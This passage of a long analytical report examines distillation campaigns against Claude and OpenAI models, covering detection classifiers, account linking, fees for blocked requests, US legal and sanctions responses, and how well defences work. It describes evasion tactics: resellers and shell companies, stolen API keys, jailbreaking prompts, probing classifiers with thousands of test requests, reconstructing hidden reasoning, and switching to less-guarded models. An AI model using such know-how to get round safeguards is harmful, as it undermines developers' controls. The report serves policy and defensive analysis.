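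Anthropic therefore needs evidence beyond the accounts themselves to name a laboratory. It says that it compared internet addresses, request metadata (data about a request other than its text) and technical infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's published product plans. Anthropic's post doesn't reproduce the underlying records, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

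Some resellers also keep copies of the exchanges and sell them. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, which had collected them from people using Claude through intermediaries. A laboratory that buys transcripts does not need to send Claude any requests, so it has no account for Anthropic to ban.

Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to collect training data. That is plausible, but the choice of models is weak evidence. Chinese customers can get Chinese models without a middleman, so any reseller serving them has a commercial reason to focus on American ones.

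Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. If so, the same requests let the companies serve customers and collect training data. Because customers wrote these requests for their own tasks, the requests would lack the repetition that revealed the February campaigns.

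The customers apparently didn't know their messages were reaching Anthropic. In one case, a user Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military asked what they took to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person. In another, an engineer building a system for a large state-owned company exposed working passwords. These details show how closely Anthropic examines suspicious traffic, including messages from people who never agreed to its terms.

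### From a signal to a ban

Anthropic's staff first look for irregular metadata that ties accounts to a reseller, then try to trace the group to one organisation and act against the whole group. Banning only part of a group at a time works badly. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has since banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began.

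If an account only looks suspicious, for example because someone seems to be operating it from China, Anthropic can require an identity check and ban the account if the holder doesn't complete it. It has also tightened verification for education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

Classifiers screen the requests themselves, separating attempts to extract Claude's capabilities from everything else. The newest one looks for requests that try, openly or indirectly, to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, and it works in two stages. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of that design for a different safeguard. In that system, a probe that needs little compute screens all traffic by reading Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as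 it processes text. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which rarely runs, so the whole system adds only about 1% to computing costs.

The same design can reduce mistakes. Suppose that the cheap screen picks out 95% of illicit requests and 2% of honest ones. The stronger classifier then confirms 95% of the illicit requests it receives and, wrongly, 5% of the honest ones. Over both stages, the system blocks

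$$0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001,$$

or 90% of illicit requests and 0.1% of honest ones. The stronger classifier has to read only about one request in fifty. It never sees an illicit request that the screen misses, however, so it makes sense to set the screen to be too suspicious and let the stronger classifier correct it.

These rates are invented, but Anthropic does claim a false positive rate (the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked) below 0.1%. Anthropic also calls the system "roughly as robust as" the filters that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons, according to The Straits Times. KultureGeek reports that internal and external teams tried to get around the classifiers and that Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to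 Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

Strong filters on one model can also lead distillers to switch to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. When Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

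### How often a block is correct

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare distillation is among all the requests that the filter sees. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is illicit and that the filter blocks 90% of illicit requests and 0.1% of honest ones. A million requests then contain 100 illicit ones, and the filter blocks 90 of them. It also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 honest ones. The illicit share of everything it blocks is

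$$\frac{90}{90 + 1{,}000} \approx 8\%.$$

More than nine in ten blocked requests would be legitimate, even though the filter correctly allows 99.9% of legitimate requests. Banning every account with a blocked request would therefore mostly punish innocent customers.

The result depends heavily on the share of traffic that is illicit. If one request in 100 were illicit, about 90% of blocked requests would be illicit. Anthropic hasn't said what share of Claude's traffic is illicit, or what share of illicit traffic the classifier catches. Anthropic reports that Alibaba's campaign peaked at about 3 million exchanges a day. If that were one request in 10,000, Claude would have been handling 30 billion exchanges a day, so the illicit share may have been higher during that campaign.

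Linking accounts makes blocking more accurate because it lets investigators look where distillation is common. If half the requests from a group of accounts that share a payment method are illicit, about 99.9% of the requests the same filter blocks from that group will be illicit.

It also lets them combine weak evidence from many accounts. Suppose an account sends 56 requests in ten days, like the average Moonshot account, and a reseller has hidden the distillation so well that only one request in twenty is illicit. The filter would block two or three of the account's requests, which an investigator might overlook. Across twenty such accounts, 56 of the 1,120 requests would be illicit, and the filter would block about 50. It would block about one request in total across twenty honest accounts of the same size.

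The filter's mistakes are probably not random, although this calculation assumes they are. A teacher who asks Claude to explain every step of a thousand exercises may trigger the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Linking accounts also makes each mistake more harmful. If investigators wrongly tie a small company to a reseller because the two share a payment service, every employee could lose access at once.

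### Charging for blocked requests

Anthropic used to not charge for requests that its classifiers blocked, so people could look for ways past the classifiers without paying for failed attempts. In one case described in the September report, a laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory used the few methods that worked in a larger campaign.

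Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. KultureGeek reports that the charge applies only where Anthropic estimates the filter's error rate at below 0.1%. Anthropic also caps usage by persistent offenders, according to The Tribune.

The charge for blocked requests probably matters more during a campaign than during testing. Suppose it is five cents per request. The 12,000 test requests would cost at most $600, which no laboratory would notice. But if the filter blocked nine in ten requests, a laboratory that wanted a million usable answers would have to send 10 million and pay $450,000 for the 9 million that failed. An honest customer who sent a million requests a month would pay about $50 for the thousand or so blocked by mistake.

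Honest customers can reasonably resent even $50, because they pay for Anthropic's error and get nothing in return. Clubic presents the charge as a price that legitimate users pay to protect Claude. Anthropic says that resellers often use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the passwords that identify a customer's software. If a reseller uses a stolen key, the key's owner is charged for the blocked requests, so the charge doesn't deter the distiller.

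Anthropic also loses money by blocking these networks, and says it has turned away trillions of tokens of their paid traffic. At the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion would be worth $15 million. The actual loss per trillion was probably smaller, since much of agent traffic consists of long prompts, which cost less per token than answers.

Anthropic announced the 90 to 99% reduction in harvested data in its October post *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), where it called its evidence "early". The estimate covers only reasoning tokens taken through Anthropic's own platform, so it would not show whether distillers had moved to another company.

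### The companies' counts

Almost all the published figures come from Anthropic, including the June figures for Alibaba, which SCSP reported. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions the account bans by OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2025 but gives no count. Anthropic's September report mentions a threat tracker on adversarial distillation that Google published in 2026. In the table, a dash marks a detail missing from these sources.

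| Disclosure | Accused | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early 2025 | DeepSeek, among others | — | — |
| Google, 2026 | — | — | — |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | Almost 25,000 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | API users linked to Alibaba | — | — |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million (May to July) | Over 3,500 on the peak day |
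| | Moonshot | Over 23 million (May to July) | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | — |
| | Zhipu | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| | Xiaomi | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | Over 1,500 |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax in September but gave no counts for them. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

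If the June count was complete, Alibaba had sent at most about 29 million of its 151 million exchanges by 5 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with about 640,000 a day before. Either the defences in place in early summer didn't stop Alibaba from more than tripling its use of Claude after Anthropic accused it, or they had missed traffic that Anthropic later got better at recognising.

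Lambert thought the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges reported in February were negligible, but by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek collected about 80 times as many in two weeks in July 2026. At 2,000 tokens an exchange, that is 24 billion tokens, more than the 20 billion in the fine-tuning set for Lambert's Olmo 3.

An exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and also had Claude grade answers and write tasks. Xiaomi replayed conversations between its customers and its own models. Some of the traffic from Moonshot and DeepSeek served customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of those exchanges.

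SCSP calls Anthropic's counts "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified counts" and notes that they are lower bounds covering different periods. Anthropic has a commercial interest in portraying its Chinese rivals as copiers, and only it can see all the traffic. But seriously exaggerating such specific figures would be risky if a court or regulator asked for the records.

At least one US developer has also trained on a competitor's output. Elon Musk, questioned in his lawsuit against OpenAI, admitted that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget.

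### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They went further than Anthropic by listing which models each company had used, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They also concluded that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the activity and that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

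The DeepSeek list is the easiest to test because it contains dates. The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek had released the original versions of both by January 2025, so only models available by then could have contributed to them.

Of the twelve, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o clearly pass this test, and eight clearly fail it. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, the previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in March and April, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", aren't names OpenAI used. The agencies may have meant GPT-4o mini, which was available in 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

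DeepSeek could only have used the eight later models to train later versions of its own models, such as the new R1 it released in May 2025, which could have been trained on Claude 3.7's outputs. The agencies may have meant these later versions, but they don't distinguish between versions. Their own dates don't fit either, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out well after mid-2025. This kind of error doesn't show that the accusation is false, but it suggests that someone combined evidence from different periods without checking it against release dates.

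The advisory therefore leaves GPT-4 and GPT-4o as possible teachers for the original R1. The agencies say that the distilled skills included writing, answering questions and legal work. DeepSeek's denials in *Nature* didn't cover roughly 200,000 training examples of similar tasks, so the allegation is compatible with what DeepSeek has said. But the agencies don't give a number of exchanges for DeepSeek or say which skill came from which model.

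The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost is also weaker than it looks. They call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data, but 10 billion tokens at $15 per million would cost $150,000, adding less than 3% to the figure. The criticism is much stronger if the true cost means what American companies spent developing the teacher models, which the agencies don't estimate.

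The dates fit better for Moonshot. The agencies say that it used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, which appeared in July 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o. But they also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. That is an open-weight OpenAI model, so using its answers doesn't require an OpenAI account, fraudulent or not.

According to Help Net Security, the agencies recommend stronger identity checks and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that process as much as a whole company. For suspected distillers, they suggest limiting how deeply a model reasons or quietly sending requests to a weaker one. They also want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access to compare their observations, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them.

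### The answers from China

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the advisory. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called the accusations a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). Liu didn't address particular models or accounts. None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg, and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to Reuters in October, when Anthropic again used it as an example.

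The companies have specifically denied only part of what they are accused of. DeepSeek's denial covered the original V3 and R1, and Moonshot's covered Kimi K3. SCSP records a denial by Alibaba, but it concerns a separate allegation about supplying chips.

A company's silence is weak evidence of guilt. One that used resellers has little reason to discuss it, and one that Anthropic wrongly accused would struggle to prove its innocence, because Anthropic holds the records that link the accounts to a laboratory. Outsiders could more easily test the claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed off Claude's answers as their own. Customers who kept their conversations could ask Anthropic to check long answers from August 2026 onwards for Claude's watermark, though this would work only if Anthropic agreed and the model that wrote the answers carried the watermark.

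## What law and government add to the companies' rules

A distiller banned by Anthropic loses its account but keeps the answers it has already collected. A court could award damages or forbid sales of the model trained on those answers, and a government could cut off the laboratory's suppliers and payments. American developers have legal claims against a laboratory that copies their models, but most of these claims are weak or untested, and even a strong one would be hard to enforce in China.

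### Suing under the terms of service

A contract binds the people who agree to it. Suppose a reseller opens a Claude account in the name of an invented student, and a laboratory in Hangzhou buys answers through it. The laboratory never accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could sue the reseller, if it could find them. It could also argue that the laboratory induced the reseller to break the contract, but it would then have to prove what the laboratory knew.

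Anthropic would then have to put a figure on its loss. Unless the reseller used stolen cards, Anthropic received its normal price for the answers, so its loss is the business that later went to the student model. A court would have to separate the customers that model gained because of Claude's answers from those it gained because of the laboratory's own work. Researchers who train models disagree about how much such answers contribute to a student model.

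Collecting damages may be the hardest part of a lawsuit. The US and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have enforced a few American ones since 2017, but they can refuse. An arbitration award would be easier to enforce because both countries belong to the 1958 New York Convention, but a company that never agreed to arbitrate can't be forced to.

Contract law works much better against customers who sign up under their own names. Google supplies Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups. If one of them broke Google's ban on distillation, Google would know whom to sue and could look for assets in Singapore.

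Copyright law may also limit how far companies can enforce their terms of service. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's contract claims against a company that had collected public posts from its site, partly because X was trying to control the copying of material whose copyright it did not own. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers. Anthropic could reply that it sells its answers privately to customers who have agreed to conditions, whereas anyone could read the posts on X.

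### Copyright, trade secrets and hacking laws

Copyright gives developers a poor basis for a claim against distillers because US law protects only works with a human author. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this for machine-made images in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic also assign customers whatever rights they have in their models' answers, so if an answer did have an owner, it would probably be the distiller who asked for it.

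The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. That covers a model's weights but not an answer sent to a paying customer. The Act also allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it. A developer has a better claim over reasoning that it hides or encrypts, because a distiller who obtains it by deception may be using what the Act calls improper means. Hiding the reasoning may therefore help a developer in court, even if summaries of it still teach a student model a good deal.

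*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is a partial precedent for claims over large numbers of answers. A firm's website gave free insurance quotes to anyone who asked, and a rival used a program to collect millions of them. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation of the database behind the quotes, even though each quote was public. A language model has no stored database of answers, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to a model's abilities.

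The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main hacking statute, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money hadn't broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer with a valid account who trains a model on the answers is in a similar position. The Act applies more readily to a laboratory that returns under false names after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company had violated the Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop. Using stolen API keys is the clearest violation.

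The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, judges that these two statutes are probably not enough against industrial-scale extraction with state links. That seems right, though mainly because the US has no extradition treaty with China and a laboratory without American assets can ignore a judgment. Motorola won hundreds of millions of dollars in a trade-secret case against Hytera, a Chinese radio manufacturer, but Hytera sold its radios in the United States. Better statutory definitions alone wouldn't bring a laboratory with no US presence to court, which is why the 2026 proposals rely on sanctions.

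### Accusations and threats of sanctions

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal departments a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, it describes industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that use proxy accounts and jailbreaking prompts, which get round a model's safeguards. It names no companies, as Defense One (2026) noted. In the memorandum, the government promises to share what it knows with American developers, help them coordinate and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memorandum sets administration policy but creates no offence or penalty.

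The next day, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). In July, Michael Kratsios, who had signed the memorandum, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Moonshot has denied the accusation.

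Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most direct threat. He wrote in a post on 22 July that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Bessent had also said the government was finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. He can't have meant the Claude watermark, which Anthropic didn't announce until August. He may have meant Google's, or used "watermarks" loosely to mean telltale phrases.

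The government already had the means to act. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that in June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer of open-weight models over distillation. Zhou also reports that David Sacks, who made the first public accusation against DeepSeek, now suggests that the companies' own defences make government action less urgent.

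Another existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, provides for sanctions on foreigners involved in significant theft of American trade secrets. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government consider using it. Any such case would depend on the unsettled question of whether a model's answers, or only its hidden reasoning, can be a trade secret.

Sanctions would also affect American companies. Just Security expects that an Entity List designation would oblige cloud providers and API intermediaries to screen customers for links to the listed laboratory. Blocking the laboratory's property would go further, disrupting payments and hosting and raising hard questions for American firms with products built on its open-weight models. The Commerce Department issued a binding rule in November 2026, but it concerns Chinese access to chip clusters.

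### The bill in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, to train or improve another model, by getting round access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that specifically prohibit training on the model's output. Officials may infer that purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the queries.

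Breaching a developer's terms is therefore enough to count as an attack, even without deception. A start-up in Munich that used its own name and credit card to collect answers to train a customer-service model could count as an attacker if the developer's terms forbade it. The Center for Data Innovation objects that the definition relies too heavily on terms of service. Developers write those terms and could change what counts as an attack by editing them.

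The bill gives the government 180 days to complete a first assessment identifying attackers and the resellers who supply them with accounts. A public list of attackers would follow, and a committee of officials would vote within 210 days on adding companies to the Entity List. Read literally, the bill applies that vote only to companies identified after the first assessment, so any laboratory named in that assessment would not face the vote. If officials took the full 180 days, they would have 30 days to find new names. The Commerce Department could still list a laboratory from the first assessment under existing powers, and the president could block its property, though the bill doesn't require this.

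Just Security defends that discretion because a president who can withhold sanctions can give a laboratory a reason to stop. It also values the public findings, since Entity List decisions usually rest on records that outsiders never see. But the bill forbids the government to publish a company's confidential information without the company's consent, so a laboratory could be listed without seeing the evidence. As introduced, the bill has no procedure for contesting a listing. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, includes critics' proposal for a public summary of the evidence behind each accusation, which would remedy part of this problem.

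Huizenga offered the bill again in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The new text moved the assessment and the list from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the measure (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). Eastland reported in early December that leaders had cleared three chip measures for the final defence bill, and H.R. 8283 was not one of them (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*).

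Other bills were pending. The AI Cyber Defense Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks and develop ways to prevent them, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. The standards would be voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* says NIST would have no deadline for writing them. Zhou describes a section of the Senate's defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from using many Chinese models and models distilled from them. This ban could exclude an American contractor's model trained on DeepSeek's answers, even if DeepSeek had allowed the training.

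### Sharing warnings between rivals

Developers could share information about suspicious accounts without waiting for Congress. If a reseller runs forty accounts at each of five companies, each company sees only a small cluster, but the companies would find all two hundred if they shared a list of payment cards and internet addresses. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange warnings about such accounts there. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that companies still shared limited information about distillation because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

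US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a list of a reseller's stolen cards has almost no effect on prices or choice, and such narrow exchanges would probably be lawful, according to Just Security. An agreement that all five companies would refuse a particular customer, or would hide their reasoning to the same degree, would be much harder to defend because customers would have nowhere else to go. Cautious company lawyers may block both, since each case needs its own analysis.

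The government has cleared up similar doubts about competition law before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that competition law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and in 2015 Congress wrote an exemption into law. The Law Reform Institute, the Just Security contributor's organisation, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation. H.R. 8283 would only set up a confidential channel between companies and the government, but in NSTM-4 the government also promises to help companies coordinate with one another.

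An exemption should be narrow, to protect customers as well as competition. A small firm wrongly linked to a reseller could lose access to every leading American model in a day. Each company would need to check a shared warning against its own records before acting on it.

### Whether copying answers is theft

Bessent called distillation "IP theft", but copyright law probably doesn't recognise a property right in a model's answers. The case for calling it theft anyway is that rivals benefit from research they didn't pay for. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind at what he estimates is 5 to 10% of the cost, then overtake American companies if those companies' funding falters. However, copying a competitor's product cheaply is often lawful, and customers benefit from the lower prices.

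Chinese developers can point out that distillation is standard practice, which Anthropic accepts. China's government has defended its companies, and in September it also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). That threat, together with the administration's reluctance over the Entity List in June, makes sanctions less likely than the speeches suggest.

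American developers could also be accused of hypocrisy. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing them for training on the plaintiffs' work without permission or payment. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books, but did not extend that ruling to building a library from pirated copies, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. If training on an author's copyrighted book is lawful, it is hard to see why training on Claude's uncopyrighted answer should be theft. Many websites also forbid automated copying in their terms, so a rule that treats every breach of terms as an attack would also cover how much American training data was collected.

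Fedasiuk, writing on the defence site *War on the Rocks*, adds that a ban on distillation would protect two or three leading laboratories and harm everyone else. The developers' terms already restrict American start-ups and Alibaba equally. H.R. 8283 would add government penalties only for foreigners, so it would not apply to xAI, whose owner has admitted training on OpenAI's output.

Fedasiuk proposes punishing industrial-scale fraud and leaving distillation alone. The similar proposals that 何 reports would apply only to cases involving both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. This is the most defensible approach. It matches the distinction in *Bartz* between training on a text and how the developer obtained it, and it would not punish the start-up in Munich, which deceived nobody. Opening thousands of accounts under invented names with stolen cards would clearly be punishable.

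The fraud test has gaps. A subsidiary in Singapore that distils Gemini through an account in its own name breaks Google's terms without hiding its identity, though Google could still sue it for breach of contract. A laboratory that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic alleges SenseTime did, may never have deceived the developer. The developer has little recourse against such a buyer unless the law also covers those who knowingly buy the proceeds of fraud.

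Critics can also object that the restrictions cause much of the deception. Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from using Claude for any purpose, so even an engineer who only wants help with code has to hide their identity. Requiring systematic extraction as well as fraud for sanctions answers this objection, because the engineer's false account would break Anthropic's rules without exposing an employer to sanctions.

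## Whether the restrictions have slowed Chinese developers

The US government has threatened sanctions over distillation, but efforts to stop it have relied mostly on the companies' own restrictions, which came in two waves. In 2025 OpenAI began checking identities, Google and Anthropic started hiding their models' reasoning, as OpenAI already did, and Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled customers. In the second half of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made the hidden reasoning much harder to extract. Extraction continued on a very large scale after the first wave. The second has probably slowed Chinese developers, since people close to Chinese laboratories describe delays, but a US chip rule that took effect in November 2026 makes it harder to tell what caused them.

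### The measures of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported distillation campaigns that took place after their 2025 measures. OpenAI introduced its identity check in April 2025, and Anthropic announced its ownership rule that September. The five campaigns that Anthropic counted in its September 2026 report all fall between March and July 2026, about six months or more after the rule. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a post of 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract hidden reasoning that began, as far as OpenAI could see, in the first week of July, fifteen months after the identity check. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

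The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 are weaker evidence because Anthropic gave no dates for them, so some of the 16 million exchanges may have taken place before the ownership rule.

There might have been even more extraction without the measures, but nobody has published a count for the period before April 2025 to compare against. The later counts probably also rose for unrelated reasons, as Claude became more useful for training other models and Anthropic got better at recognising extraction. Even so, Alibaba was sending Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at the peak of its campaign, at least eight months after Anthropic had barred it, so the ban did not work in any useful sense. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged the defences insufficient in June, before Alibaba's campaign had ended.

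Of the 2025 measures, hiding the models' reasoning most clearly changed what distillers did. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues could record Gemini's reasoning traces directly. According to Anthropic's February account, DeepSeek had Claude reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and Moonshot tried in a later phase to rebuild Claude's traces. Reconstruction is more expensive because it uses extra tokens, and the result may differ from how the model actually reached its answer, but distillers evidently still thought it worth having.

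### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026

Both companies have published figures for their newer measures. Anthropic estimated on 12 October that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens through its own platform. KultureGeek points out that nobody outside the company has audited the estimate, and Clubic notes that it rests on internal evaluations.

The estimate leaves out the other outputs that distillers take from Claude, such as final answers, summaries, grades and newly written tasks, which are useful for training but are not reasoning tokens. According to SBS News, an employee of a Chinese company told The Information that staff there repeatedly have an American model criticise and correct the answers of the company's own model. This produces training data without access to the American model's hidden reasoning.

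Some Claude models also have weaker protection than others. In October the new two-stage classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, according to KultureGeek. Anthropic plans to add it to any future model capable enough to attract distillers, but less advanced models don't necessarily have it.

At the low end of the 90 to 99% range, a cut leaves ten times as much reasoning as at the high end. Suppose all of the roughly 190 million exchanges in Anthropic's September report had yielded reasoning, and the same laboratories tried again on the same scale. They would still get reasoning from 19 million exchanges after a 90% cut, more than the whole February total, and from 1.9 million after a 99% cut, more than twice the 805,000 items on which DeepSeek trained its small models. The real numbers would be lower, since many of the exchanges had other purposes, but the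 difference could decide whether a laboratory gets enough reasoning.

A count of this kind can also include only the extraction that Anthropic recognises. If $E_0$ and $E_1$ are the true amounts before and after the new measures, and $d_0$ and $d_1$ are the shares that Anthropic detects, then the fraction that appears to remain is

$$\frac{d_1 E_1}{d_0 E_0}.$$

Suppose Anthropic used to detect 90% of extraction and now detects 45%, because the remaining distillers are the most careful. A true fall of 80% in extraction would then look like a fall of 90%, since $0.45 \times 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.1$. If detection has improved instead, the true fall is larger than the published one. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not yet seen an extremely sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences. That could mean no one has tried or that Anthropic hasn't noticed.

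OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, reports the company's own tests of how often automated attackers that adapted to its defences could make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. Attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

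If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a distiller needs on average $1/p$ attempts for each trace. For reasoning in the current request, that makes

$$\frac{1}{0.229} \approx 4.4 \quad \text{before, and} \quad \frac{1}{0.009} \approx 111 \quad \text{after.}$$

A million traces would take about 111 million requests instead of 4.4 million. Traffic on that scale would be expensive and easy to notice.

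A low average success rate can still hide a method that works. If an attacker tried a thousand methods equally often and two of them succeeded every time, the average would be 0.2%, and a distiller would use those two. The laboratory that sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests was looking for such methods. The attackers in OpenAI's own test could also adapt, so they would probably have found an obvious one, but a laboratory that badly wants the data could spend months searching and might find one they missed.

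OpenAI has also challenged the idea that summaries teach a student model as much as full traces. Asianet Newsable describes an internal OpenAI study in which models trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries. Further reinforcement learning did not remove the advantage when the models had more computing power for each answer. Javaheri and colleagues had found almost no difference after reinforcement learning, but they tested small models on mathematics. Both results may be right, because a summary of cybersecurity work tends to omit the many attempts and abandoned approaches, while a summary of a mathematical solution often keeps the important steps. OpenAI has an interest in showing that hidden traces are worth protecting, and its study would be more convincing if outsiders could repeat it.

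Outsiders can learn much less from the number of banned accounts. OpenAI has closed between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, and says that campaigns became much more frequent in the summer of 2026. Bans rise when a company gets better at finding distillers or when there are more distillers to find.

### From Claude to GPT-6 Astra to Gemini

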